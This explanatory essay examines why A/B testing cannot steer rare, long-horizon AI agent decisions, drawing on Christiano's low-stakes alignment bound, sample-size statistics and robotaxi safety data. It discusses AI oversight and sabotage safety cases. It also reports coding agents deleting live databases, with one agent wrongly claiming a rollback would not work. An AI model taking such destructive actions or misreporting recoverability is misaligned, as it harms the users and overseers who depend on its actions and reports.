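# Why A/B testing does not carry over to rare, long-horizon decisions by AI agents

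## How A/B tests let platform owners steer their algorithms

In an A/B test, a company gives randomly chosen users one of two versions of a live product, logs what they do, and compares the averages. Search engines, social networks, online shops and streaming services use these tests to decide which software changes to keep, including changes to the algorithms that rank search results, posts and videos. Each version is called a variant, and the number used to compare variants, such as clicks, return visits, purchases or minutes watched, is called a metric.

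A/B testing suits software that makes billions of small, similar choices. Companies now also give work to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps. Some of this work, such as negotiating a company's supply contracts, can consist of a few large choices whose results take years to arrive. There is a fairly simple argument that an owner cannot steer an agent doing such work the way a platform steers its feed. Whether the argument succeeds depends on what an A/B test requires and how much control it gave platform owners in the first place.

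### One change to a ranking algorithm

Take the feed of a social platform. For every post that could appear, a model predicts how likely the user is to click on it, like it or comment on it. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the products, and sorts the posts by the total:

$$\text{score} = w_{\text{click}}\,p_{\text{click}} + w_{\text{like}}\,p_{\text{like}} + w_{\text{comment}}\,p_{\text{comment}} + \dots$$

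*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a weighted sum like this as the typical core of a ranking algorithm, though the full version often has hundreds more terms. Platforms would like to know which weights keep users coming back over the long run, but Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on how to estimate them. Suppose an engineer suspects that the comment weight is too high, because quarrels attract comments, and wants to halve it. Nobody can calculate in advance how that would change a hundred million feeds, so the engineer runs a test.

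The first step is random assignment. Software in effect flips a coin for each user in the test to decide whether they get the old weight (the control group) or the new one. If the engineer had let people opt in instead, the volunteers would probably have been keen users with free time, who come back often whatever the feed looks like. Random assignment spreads free time, age and temperament evenly across both groups, apart from chance, so the comment weight is the only systematic difference. Researchers without access to an experiment have to rely on statistical adjustments, and Tech Policy Press' *Experiments are the best kind of transparency* says the resulting answers are never quite as convincing as those from an experiment.

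The groups can be a small part of the user base. Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* describes switching a new feature on for a small percentage of people, usually 0.1% at first. Google handles billions of searches a day, so even that group should produce roughly a million searches daily. Other companies use larger groups. The tests in *A/B Agent* (2026), a paper on industrial recommender systems, each used 10% of real traffic, with a control group of the same size.

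Next, the team should choose a metric before it sees any results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) takes as its standard case a ranking change that a platform judges on seven days of clicks, likes, comments, reshares and return visits, although the platform cares about how many people use the product daily six months later. How well the seven-day results predict six-month use is a separate problem. A badly chosen metric can make a harmful change look like an improvement. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues) gives the example of a search engine that degrades its results. People have to search more, so the number of queries goes up, and a team that judged by queries would launch the worse engine.

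The analyst then compares the average in the control group, $\bar{Y}_A$, with the average in the group with the new weight, $\bar{Y}_B$. The estimated effect is $\bar{Y}_B - \bar{Y}_A$, and the relative lift is $\bar{Y}_B/\bar{Y}_A - 1$. If control users opened the app on an average of 4.00 of the seven days and the other group averaged 4.02, the lift is 0.5%. Two groups with identical feeds would also differ a little by chance, so before launching the new weight, the analyst checks that chance alone would rarely produce a gap this big. The number of users needed depends on the size of the effect and on how much users vary.

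*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) treats the decision to launch a change as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the change does not improve the metric, and the error to avoid is launching a change when the null hypothesis is true. Analysts can make this error more often than they realise by checking the results every day and stopping on the first day that favours a launch, or by choosing the metric or user segment after seeing which one came out well.

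Finally, the platform owner either launches the new weight to everyone or reverts the test group to the old one. If the idea failed, a small share of users will have had slightly worse feeds for a week or so.

### Why this counts as control

Nobody read a feed during the test. Managers can control work done by others in broadly two ways. They can prescribe the method and check that people follow it, or they can measure the results and leave the method alone. The A/B test is a very pure form of the second. The engineer does not need to know why a lower comment weight brought people back, or whether it improved any particular user's day. Google says that people do not choose or arrange the results on Search. When its staff find a query with poor results, they look for a fix that will also improve many other queries.

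A platform owner would learn little from inspecting single decisions, because users don't engage with most recommended posts. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), Arvind Narayanan puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post at under 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. He explains that individual people are hard to predict, while the same algorithms are accurate in the aggregate. A reviewer checking ranking decisions one at a time would find failures nearly everywhere and would have trouble telling a good algorithm from a bad one.

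Engineers are also not very good at predicting which changes will work. *Evaluating A/B Testing Methodologies via Sample Splitting* (2025) cites published "success rates" of about 5 to 35 percent for A/B tests at several large programmes. At the low end, nineteen out of twenty changes that professionals thought worth building and testing did not succeed. Much of the improvement therefore comes from testing changes and discarding the ones that fail. The owner can keep trying ideas that are mostly bad because it is so easy to find out which ones are bad.

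Owners also steer their algorithms by changing the metric their A/B tests select for. Until 2012 YouTube optimised for clicks, which Narayanan says made clickbait thumbnails ubiquitous. The company then switched to watch time, so a click that led to only a few seconds of viewing counted for almost nothing. This let YouTube discourage clickbait without reviewing its videos to decide which thumbnails were misleading.

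### The scale of it

The fullest recent account of industry practice comes from Sigerson and colleagues, who held a daylong workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. They report that platforms with more than 10 million monthly active users run between 10,000 and 100,000 or more experiments a year. The public figures they cite include more than 25,000 a year at Booking.com, about 100,000 at Microsoft and "hundreds of thousands" at Meta.

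A typical experiment lasts between 3 days and 3 months. Social platforms can sometimes finish in under a week, but travel sites need longer because people book trips less often than they use social media. Longer tests are unusual, but at least seven platforms run some experiments on a single feature for three months or more, and Airbnb's tests of pricing algorithms typically take four months.

Google reports that it ran 16,871 live traffic experiments on Search in 2023 and launched 4,781 changes. Search Engine Land's *Google launched more than 1,600 new changes in search last year* gives Google's earlier figures of 9,800 live experiments and 1,653 launches in a year. Google's reviewers also use other evidence, so dividing launches by experiments would be misleading. In 2023 that evidence included 124,942 side-by-side comparisons, in which paid raters saw two sets of results and said which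 they preferred.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a hierarchy of metrics that connects these thousands of small tests to the company's goals. The bottom level consists of the predicted clicks and quality scores inside the ranking formula. The next level is the launch metrics, which teams usually read after one or two weeks. Teams may also have goals over 6 to 12 months, which they measure against a holdout group, a set of users who received none of the new features in that time. The top level consists of company-wide numbers such as revenue and daily active users. An executive who wants more daily users sets a target instead of adjusting the formula's weights herself, and teams try changes until the lower-level metrics improve.

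### People still make the launch decision

People still decide which changes to launch. Sigerson and colleagues report that the participants agreed that estimated effects are only one of several inputs to a launch decision, which often also depends on costs and benefits that the aggregate metrics leave out. At Google, engineers, search analysts and legal and privacy experts review the data before a change goes live.

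Platform owners have to use judgement when metrics disagree. *Learning-to-Rank with Nested Feedback* (2024) describes one test on an app with a main feed and a second feed that opened from it. Two new ranking models increased likes, shares, favourites and time spent on the second feed, but reduced time spent on the main feed. The researchers saw this as good news. They took it to mean that users were reaching the second feed sooner, and they inferred from the figures that people now spent more time there overall than on the main feed. That reading is plausible, but it depended on the researchers' judgement.

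Sometimes a company has to choose between a metric and something it values for other reasons. In early 2021, as Narayanan tells it, Facebook trained models on user surveys to label posts "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and tried showing the bad ones to fewer people. Objectionable content declined, but people also opened the app less often. Facebook knew from the experiment how much usage it would lose with this version, and decided to deploy a weaker one.

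AI agents have recently begun to do some of the engineers' work in this process. *AutoLR* (2026) describes a group of agents that propose changes to a recommender system, write the code and run offline trials, while humans keep authority over live A/B tests and full rollout. The system logged 1,586 completed evaluations across two recommendation scenarios and nine production launch reviews, all for candidates that engineers had picked. The paper also documents how automated selection can go wrong when a lucky result becomes the new baseline. Later comparisons then start from noise, and the system can record progress that nobody can reproduce.

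The *AutoLR* case shows that an agent's involvement does not by itself make A/B testing hard. An agent's proposed ranking changes are easy to check with an A/B test because the platform can try each one on thousands of users the following week.

### How much control it was

Narayanan would object to much of the above, because he thinks engineers have very little control over the effects of recommendation algorithms. His main example is the "meaningful social interactions" formula that Facebook adopted in 2018 to favour posts from friends and family over those from media and brands. The formula gave a reshare thirty times the weight of a like. By 2019 the company had realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. In 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5 but left the weight on comments high. Narayanan suspects that this again rewarded divisive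 posts.

He also points to harms that no A/B test can detect, however long it runs. The comparison assumes that the version one user gets does not affect other users. If a feed damages democracy, the control group is harmed too, so the difference between the averages stays at zero.

Both points are sound, and they narrow what an agent's owner stands to lose. A/B tests let a platform push a chosen metric in a chosen direction and undo changes that push it the wrong way. They have never let it control everything the algorithm does to the world. This limited control is still very valuable to the companies that have it, and an owner could lose it when an agent takes over rare, long-horizon decisions.

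### The argument that agents escape it

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Platform owners control their ranking algorithms largely by A/B test, without understanding or inspecting single decisions.
2. Steering by A/B test needs five things:
   - cheap mistakes, so that the owner can afford to try a version that may be worse;
   - many repetitions, so that luck averages out;
   - comparable cases, so that the average describes something;
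   - fast outcomes, so that results arrive while the owner can still act on them;
   - attributable outcomes, so that the owner can trace a result to the decision that caused it.
3. The important decisions of an AI agent lack these. They are consequential, few and unlike one another, and their results come late and mix with the effects of much else.
4. So owners cannot steer an agent's important decisions by A/B test.
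5. Nothing else gives owners comparable control over those decisions.
6. So owners lose control of what matters most in the agent's work.

Step 4 is the weak conclusion that one tool, A/B testing, stops working. Step 6 is the strong conclusion, and it depends on step 5, which the first four steps don't support and which people who find the argument persuasive can easily overlook. Besides A/B tests, platforms already use raters, legal reviewers and rules that engineers wrote by hand. A company that employs human negotiators doesn't A/B test them either.

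Step 3 applies only to important decisions, and much of what agents do is frequent, low-stakes and quick to check. It may also hold for one owner and not another, since the company that builds an agent can see the results of many customers, while each customer sees only its own. The effect also depends on which of the five conditions fails. With too few cases, the owner gets an imprecise answer. With slow outcomes, the answer may be clear but come too late. If mistakes are serious enough, the owner may refuse to run the test, however informative it would be.

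The argument has no single author, but Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) comes closest to its first half. Christiano writes that someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many persuasion strategies and see which ones work. Such trial and error is powerful for "any goal that can be easily measured over short time periods". Someone who wants to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice cannot rely on this method, and has to understand what they are doing and why it would turn out well. Christiano's worry differs from the numbered argument. He expects optimisation for measurable goals to become so strong that it crowds out other goals, and does not specifically discuss decisions that are too rare to test.

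*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes something like step 6 at the scale of whole societies. It argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state in small steps as AI takes over human thinking and labour, weakening both explicit controls and the quieter influence people have by taking part. This claim is about displacement, so it would not follow from the failure of A/B tests and could be true even if they worked perfectly.

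*Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, an article in Understanding AI, challenges step 5 by proposing that humans not hand over that much power. Agents can do routine tasks under supervision while humans keep the higher-level strategic decisions. The article quotes the usual reply, from a 2024 paper by the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, that companies might have to cut back on expensive human checking or lose to competitors that do, and answers that this "reflects a failure of imagination". If the article is right, owners would still be in charge even if the weak conclusion held in full, though their companies would work somewhat more slowly and spend more on salaries.

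### Forty supplier contracts

A hypothetical case can put numbers on the five conditions. A manufacturer of industrial pumps uses an agent to negotiate with its suppliers. The agent concludes 40 contracts a year, each lasting three years. Some are for cardboard boxes, which a dozen firms could deliver within a week. One is for the electronic controllers in every pump, which only two firms in the world make.

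The manufacturer wants to know whether a new version of the agent, which concedes on price in return for stiffer penalties on late delivery, does better than the current one. It could copy the platforms by randomly assigning 20 of the year's negotiations to each version and comparing the averages. But even the low end of Sigerson and colleagues' range means as many experiments in a day or two as this agent has decisions in a year.

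The manufacturer learns a contract's price on the day of signing but its full cost only when the three years are up, because that cost includes late shipments, defects, disputes and perhaps the bankruptcy of a supplier. By the time the first contract expires, the agent has signed about 120. If deliveries under one of them were late, the cause may be the terms the agent accepted, a port strike, or a buyer at the manufacturer who sent in the orders late. If the new version turns out to be worse, the manufacturer can switch it off in a minute, but the 20 contracts it negotiated stay in force.

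## Why low stakes make trial and error safe

A failed test gives a platform slightly worse feeds for a week, but it ties the pump manufacturer to bad contracts for three years. Paul Christiano's 2021 post *Low-stakes alignment* explains why this difference matters and when an owner can rely on correcting mistakes after they happen.

Christiano had training in mind, in which an owner lets an AI system make decisions, scores them, retrains the system on the scores, and repeats. As with an A/B test, the owner finds out what is wrong with a system by letting it act, so the mistakes along the way have to be tolerable.

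He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than the owner needs to collect new data and retrain. So the stakes depend partly on how quickly the owner can do this. An agent that could ruin a company through a year of bad decisions may still be low-stakes if the company retrains it every night. The definition excludes AI systems that could quickly corrupt their own training or take control of resources from people, since nobody could then correct them.

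Video games are among the lowest-stakes settings for trial and error. *Trial without Error* (2017), a paper on human supervision of game-playing agents, notes that Atari games contain no catastrophic actions, because researchers don't care if an agent dies millions of times while it learns.

### The formal version

Suppose an AI system makes $T$ decisions in a row. Christiano compares it with an aligned system, meaning one that acts as people would want. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected utility, or overall value to people, if the system gives output $y$ at step $t$ and every later decision is an aligned one. Two more quantities complete the definition:

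- $\rho$ is an upper limit on how much $U_t$ can differ between two outputs at the same step. It is the most that one decision can cost.
- $k$ is the delay, counted in decisions. By the time the system makes decision $t+k$, its owner has been able to train it on all data up to step $t$.

The goal is a total loss, relative to the aligned system, of no more than

$$O(\rho k\sqrt{T}),$$

where the $O$ means "up to some constant multiplier". A system that made the worst possible choice every time could lose $\rho T$. Dividing the bound by $T$ gives an average loss per decision of about $\rho k/\sqrt{T}$, which halves every time the number of decisions quadruples. Christiano adds that the bound means something only when $\rho k$, the damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

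The clause about later decisions being aligned looks like a technicality, but the argument needs it. Start with a system that makes every decision well, and swap in the real system's first decision. The loss is $U_1(y_1^*) - U_1(y_1)$, where $y_1^*$ is the aligned output and $y_1$ the real one. Then swap in the second decision, then the third. After $T$ swaps every decision is the real one, and the losses add up to the whole shortfall:

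$$\text{total loss} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\right].$$

The owner can therefore count against each decision only the damage it caused. The same clause means that $\rho$ already assumes the best possible clean-up afterwards. If a later decision can undo a mistake with little further damage, the mistake hardly raises $\rho$, however bad it looked at the time.

### New kinds of input

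Online learning, the theory of decision-makers who learn as they go, studies sums of losses like this one. Its main measure is regret, which *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (Hazan, 2019) defines as the decision-maker's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed decision in hindsight. For some kinds of loss, researchers can prove that regret grows only as $\sqrt{T}$.

These proofs hold even if an adversary chooses the losses, so future cases need not resemble past ones. This is why Christiano can set aside distributional shift, the worry that a system will meet inputs unlike those it learned from. If a new video format appears and a platform's model ranks it badly, the platform retrains on the new data and the ranking recovers, without anyone having to foresee the format. Each bad decision in between adds at most $\rho$ to the total loss, and the bound already includes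 the losses incurred while adapting.

The one restriction on the adversary is that the losses it imposes must have a limit. Hazan explains that without one, the learner might never recover from the first step. In Christiano's version, that limit is $\rho$. The theory therefore applies even when inputs are unfamiliar, as long as the loss from each mistake is limited.

### What the proof leaves out

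The proof covers only convex losses. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so a learner that keeps going downhill ends up at the bottom. Neural networks have losses with many valleys, and gradient descent, the usual way of training them, can settle in a poor one. Christiano concedes that he can't prove his bound for neural networks. He argues that aligned and unaligned models are equally affected by training that settles in a poor valley, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. The experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with a similar bound, and he was prepared to change his mind if other experiments were not.

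Later work gives him some support. Suggala and Netrapalli (2019), in *Online Non-Convex Learning*, prove that no deterministic algorithm can drive average regret to zero when losses are non-convex. They then recover the $\sqrt{T}$ rate with an algorithm that adds random noise to the total of past losses and picks the decision that minimises the result. The algorithm needs a subroutine that solves each optimisation problem almost perfectly, which they consider reasonable because gradient descent seems to find near-optimal solutions for deep networks in practice. Their bound also grows with the number of parameters the learner can adjust, and a large neural network has billions. For real agents, then, the formula is a better guide to what makes trial and error work than to how much money an owner might lose.

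Christiano's argument also supposes that the owner can compute the utilities exactly. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work with feedback that misses some errors. If a fully trained system still errs in a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases, their bound becomes

$$O(\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\varepsilon' T).$$

The second term grows in proportion to $T$ because further practice cannot fix errors that don't show up in the feedback. The average loss therefore never falls below $\rho\varepsilon'$.

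### Ten years of feeds and ten years of contracts

We can estimate how much the guarantee depends on fast, frequent feedback by ignoring the constant multiplier and counting each feedback period as one step.

A platform that gets useful feedback every day for ten years has $T=3{,}650$ and $k=1$. Its bound is $\rho\sqrt{3{,}650}$, or about $60\rho$, which is under 2% of the worst case of $3{,}650\rho$.

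The pump manufacturer reviews its negotiating agent once a year and learns how contracts turned out after three, so ten years gives $T=10$ and $k=3$. Now the bound is $3\rho\sqrt{10}$, about $9.5\rho$ out of a possible $10\rho$. An agent that chose as badly as possible nearly every year would stay within it. (The two values of $\rho$ also differ, since one covers a day of ranking and the other a year of contracts.)

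Treating slow outcomes as a larger $k$ is an inference from the post, where Christiano introduces $k$ as the delay before retraining. For decisions that may bring no feedback for years, he instead lowers the goal to doing as well as an aligned system *in expectation*, judged by what people could know at the time. The manufacturer would then score a contract on the day of signing. This shortens the delay, but the scores can be wrong, and errors that scoring doesn't catch count toward the second term of Buhl and colleagues' bound.

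The $9.5\rho$ is also too pessimistic, even for an owner who waits. Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026), in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*, cite a 2002 result that implies a best achievable rate of about $\rho\sqrt{kT}$ for convex losses and a fixed delay. In the contract example, that is $5.5\rho$, compared with a worst case of $10\rho$. The share of the worst case is $\sqrt{k/T}$, which depends only on how long the delay is relative to the whole period, so it is the same whether the manufacturer counts 3 years out of 10 or 120 contracts out of 400. The manufacturer would have to use the agent for 300 years to bring the share down to a tenth.

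These are worst-case figures, and the agent may well negotiate better than the manufacturer's buyers ever did. But if it does, the manufacturer can't attribute the improvement to ten years of trial and error.

### Large, irreversible, or harmful in the meantime

A decision can be high-stakes because its effect is large, because it is impossible to undo, or because it could do harm during the test, before anyone has found the problem and stopped it. A decision can have one of these properties without the others, and each matters differently to an owner who wants to experiment.

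If a platform misplaces one post in a ranking, the harm is trivial. A bad ranking formula could have a large effect if the platform gave it to everybody, but the platform can quickly restore the old one. The harm done during a test is, strictly speaking, irreversible, because users can't get that week back. But it is very small, and the platform can make it smaller by testing on fewer people.

Restoring a deleted database doesn't undo the disruption caused by its loss. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, ran into a login problem during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that this erased the live database in about nine seconds, including three months of reservations. The loss was large and seemed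 permanent, but the hosting company, Railway, restored the data from its own backups about 30 minutes after its chief executive got in touch with the PocketOS founder. The founder said the disruption lasted 30 hours in all.

As this case shows, people can misjudge whether an action is reversible while they are dealing with it, and so can agents. In 2025, an agent from Replit wiped a database and then told the user that a rollback would not work, but the user recovered the data by hand, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025).

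Reversibility also depends on the systems around the agent. Railway's dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, while the programming interface that the PocketOS agent used deleted volumes immediately. Abdelwahab says in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to the interface. In Christiano's terms, the company reduced $\rho$ for every agent that uses its service, without changing the agents.

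Contracts are designed to be hard to undo, and US law gives the manufacturer no easy way out of one just because software signed it. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) explains that agent-signed contracts can be binding under a statute from 2000, which defines "electronic agent" broadly enough to cover modern AI. The contract for cardboard boxes is still low-stakes, because the manufacturer will survive even if it overpays for three years. The contract for the electronic controllers is both large and binding, and any harm from a bad one lasts as long as the test does. The manufacturer also can't limit that harm by signing a small fraction of the contract, the way a platform can try a new formula on 0.1% of its users.

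So an owner can still experiment when an effect is small or quickly reversible, but not when it is both large and irreversible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". A learner has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and can only find out which is which by taking one. Plaut and colleagues write that nearly all of learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that a learner can recover from any error.

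Their own solution lets the learner ask a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations. They prove that its average loss relative to the mentor then tends to zero, as does the share of decisions on which it asks. But learning is very slow. If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a situation, the total loss grows roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. With $n=10$ and 3,650 decisions, that is about 2,500, ignoring constants, compared with 60 under the low-stakes bound.

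Even 60 may be far too many. If $\rho$ stands for the company's bankruptcy, a low average loss does not make trial and error safe, because the first bankruptcy ends the series. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) therefore sets a stricter target, under which the *total* expected regret must approach zero. It also recommends a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggests that without one, it may be better not to use AI for the job.

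### Harm in a thousand pieces

Low stakes make the mistakes in trial and error tolerable, but they don't guarantee that trial and error is enough, as Christiano himself points out. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days, so no single decision matters much. AI systems could still do enormous damage there if people didn't understand what the systems were doing, because the situation could deteriorate one small, incomprehensible step at a time.

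The bound assumes that the scores reflect what people care about. If each step does a little harm that the scores miss, retraining won't correct it, and the bound doesn't protect against the accumulated harm. Social media feeds may be an example. Each ranking decision has extremely low stakes, but Narayanan complained that A/B tests completely miss the decisions' combined effect on society. An owner who gives an agent only small decisions avoids sudden disasters but can still reach a bad outcome gradually.

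Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who drafted a summary of the post in its comments, read the low-stakes setting as a deliberate simplification. He wrote that "we do not expect this assumption to be true in practice", and that the point was to solve an easier problem in the hope that the solution would help with the hard one. He liked that the owner only needs a scoring rule that rewards the right behaviour in the cases the system meets, rather than in every conceivable case.

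After an exchange with Christiano, Shah added that the assumption is about the environment, not the AI system, which makes it harder to abuse. This also makes the idea usable for an owner. The manufacturer can't see whether its agent is really trying to get a good deal, but it can see that boxes are easy to replace and controllers are not.

An owner can sometimes keep the stakes low. Buhl and colleagues describe an AI research agent that works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends out something like a research paper, after which the datacentre resets. The developer then has to show that serious sabotage would take more bad actions than the agent's error rate allows in one session. Buhl and colleagues doubt that the low-stakes assumption will hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. The assumption doesn't hold for the controller contract, although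 the manufacturer might lower $\rho$ by splitting the contract into several shorter ones.

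## How many decisions a test needs

Suppose the manufacturer tries its new negotiating agent only on goods that many firms sell, such as boxes and screws, where it can tolerate a mistake. The test is now safe, but the manufacturer may still learn nothing from it. The two versions will almost never get identical results, and with only a few contracts, the difference could easily be due to luck.

### The sample-size formula

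To work out how many cases they need, people who plan A/B tests usually start from a rule of thumb, which Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, write as

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of cases in each variant. The standard deviation $\sigma$ measures how far individual cases typically lie from the average, and $\delta$ is the smallest difference between the two averages that the test should be able to detect. Because $\delta$ is squared, detecting a difference half as big takes four times as many cases.

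The 16 comes from two conventions, a 5% significance level and 80% statistical power. At a 5% significance level, a test of two identical variants will wrongly report a difference one time in twenty. Power is the chance that a test detects a difference of size $\delta$ if the difference exists. *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing* (Zhou, Lu and Shallah, 2023) sets out the derivation, in which the two conventions correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard deviations on a bell curve, and $2\times(1.96+0.84)^2$ is about 16. The 2 is there because both averages are uncertain.

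For yes-or-no outcomes, $\sigma^2$ is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the average of the two success rates. If a new ranking formula raises the share of posts users click on from 5% to 5.05%, $\sigma^2$ is about 0.048 and $\delta$ is 0.0005, so the platform needs about 3 million cases per variant. Google's smallest test groups make roughly a million searches a day, so they would reach that number in about three days.

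In practice the test takes somewhat longer, because one person's searches resemble one another, so a hundred of them provide less information than a hundred searches by different people. In an example from Zhou and colleagues at Apple, the standard formula gave a test length of one week, but accounting for this similarity raised it to four weeks, which is still practical.

Now suppose that a supply contract counts as a success if the goods arrive on time and in working order for the full three years. The current agent manages this in 80% of contracts, and the manufacturer hopes that the new one will manage 85%. This gain of five percentage points is a hundred times larger than the platform's. The formula gives

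$$n \approx \frac{16 \times 0.825 \times 0.175}{0.05^2} = 924$$

contracts per variant, or 1,848 in all. At 40 a year, the manufacturer would sign the last of them after 46 years and then wait three more to see how it turned out.

One year's contracts, split 20 and 20, are too few to reliably identify even a perfect agent. By the same formula, telling a version that never fails from one that fails a fifth of the time takes 36 contracts per variant. If the old version fails four times in its 20 contracts and the new one never does, the difference could still be luck, because chance alone would put all four failures on the same side about one time in ten.

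The manufacturer can shorten the wait by adjusting for what it knew before signing each contract, such as a supplier's record of late deliveries. If that information explains half the variation in outcomes, the test needs half as many contracts but still takes 23 years.

The manufacturer can also accept weaker evidence. A company does not have to follow the statistical conventions of scientific journals, and an owner with no reason to prefer either version can keep the one with the better average. With 82 contracts per variant, which the manufacturer could sign in about four years, the better version would come out ahead about 80% of the time. With 20 per variant, it would come out ahead about two times in three. That is still useful, but an owner who relied on such tests would choose the worse version about a third of the time.

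### Disasters that haven't happened yet

Rare disasters are much harder to measure. Suppose one contract in 1,000 goes so badly under the current agent that the factory has to close for months, and the new agent would double the rate to two in 1,000. The formula gives a sample size of about 24,000 contracts per variant, which would take the manufacturer 1,200 years.

Besides being slow, the test would produce about 24 disasters under the old version and 48 under the new one. A company that couldn't survive one disaster can't use this method, even if it signs a thousand contracts a day.

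Most owners will be looking at a record with no disasters in it at all, and they will want to know how reassuring it is. If the true disaster rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean contracts in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that the record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After a first year of 40 clean contracts, the manufacturer can rule out only disaster rates above about 7.5%, so the agent could still ruin one contract in fourteen over the long run. To lower that limit to one in 1,000, the manufacturer would need 3,000 clean contracts, which would take 75 years at 40 a year.

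*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive without a single death to show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time of the report, Google's fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009.

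The 275 million miles is a lower bound because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars do sometimes kill people, showing with 80% power that they are 20% safer than human drivers takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety and that developers would also need methods such as simulation.

The first of two good criticisms of the calculation is that less serious crashes are also evidence about deaths. A car that seldom hits anything will probably seldom kill anyone, and minor crashes are common enough to measure. In Kalra and Paddock's own figures, the failure-free distance falls from 275 million miles for deaths to 3.9 million for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. This inference depends on the rates of minor and fatal crashes rising and falling together for software as they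 do for people, which nobody could check before the cars were on the road.

The calculation also treats a car's failure rate as fixed, whereas in practice the developer studies each crash, corrects the software and updates every car. This is an advantage over human drivers, who mostly don't learn from one another's crashes. But it makes the statistics harder, because the miles the old version drove are weaker evidence about the new one.

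### What 271 million miles can show

Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, has since driven almost exactly that distance. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the figures Waymo published in September 2026 cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The percentages and differences it gives imply about 183 injury crashes, compared with about 1,024 for human drivers, and about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, compared with 58. These gaps are much too large to be luck. They also support the critics' first point, because the cars did at least as well on serious crashes as on minor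 ones.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) provides some independent support. It describes a study of about 50 million driverless miles that counted only crashes serious enough that a person would typically have reported them to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. But in Austin, where the service had begun limited operation in 2024, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. Waymo's latest figures for Austin, after 21 million miles, show 84% fewer injury crashes. The two sources count different kinds of crash, so they don't strictly conflict, but someone who had judged the Austin service on its early record would probably have drawn the wrong conclusion.

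Waymo doesn't yet report fatal crashes as a separate category because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human driving would lead to about three deaths over 271 million miles, so even a record of zero deaths over that distance would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Waymo's statistics are of limited use to an owner who wants to make decisions by A/B test, because they compare its cars with human drivers, not one version of its software with another. The company mostly pools data from different software releases, explaining that splitting the miles into smaller groups would reduce statistical power.

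Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Suppose a new release would cut this by 20%, a substantial improvement. The variance of such rare events is about equal to their average, so the sample-size formula gives roughly 540 million miles for each release in the test. That is twice the distance that all of Waymo's releases have driven combined. Waymo instead decides whether a new release is safe enough by checking it against acceptance criteria before it goes on the road.

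A large fleet can overcome rarity for only some questions. Waymo has enough data to show that its cars are much safer than human drivers, but not enough to tell from injury crashes alone whether this month's software is a little safer than last month's. Platforms answer the equivalent question about their feeds thousands of times a year.

### Money is noisier than clicks

Measuring money would keep information that a yes-or-no score discards, such as the difference between a contract that lost a thousand dollars and one that lost a million. But it might not let the manufacturer use fewer contracts, because financial outcomes can vary so much that even enormous samples leave the answer imprecise.

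*On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) analysed 25 advertising experiments at large US retailers and brokerages, with a combined budget of $2.8 million. The advertisers were in a good position to learn from these experiments because they could randomly choose who saw an advertisement and track what each person bought.

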